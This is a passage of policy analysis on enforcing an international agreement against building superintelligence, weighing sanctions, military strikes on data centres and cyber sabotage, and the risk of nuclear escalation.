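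Economic sanctions avoid this problem but have a poor record against determined governments. The Security Council imposed sanctions on North Korea after its first nuclear test in 2006, and the country has since built dozens of warheads. Broad Western sanctions have not made Russia leave Ukraine. Sanctions on the United States or China would also badly damage the countries imposing them, and either could veto Security Council sanctions against itself.

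Scher and colleagues would allow force as a last resort. They argue that states that understood the danger of superintelligence would use force anyway, and that saying so openly makes the threat clearer and easier to limit. Their precedents include three attacks on states without nuclear weapons: the bombing of Iraq in 1998, the computer worm that wrecked Iranian centrifuges around 2010, and the air strikes on Iran in 2025.

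An attack on a data centre in the United States or China could start a nuclear war. The threat of such an attack will not deter leaders who doubt that a rival would take that risk. Leaders who believe the threat have reason to bury their data centres, keep the locations secret and put their forces on alert. These steps would make inspection harder and a mistake more dangerous. The draft asks members not to retaliate against a justified strike, but a government under attack would have only minutes to decide whether the strike was justified. Cyber sabotage would kill fewer people, but the victim might be unable to tell whether it was aimed only at AI chips or was the start of a wider attack.
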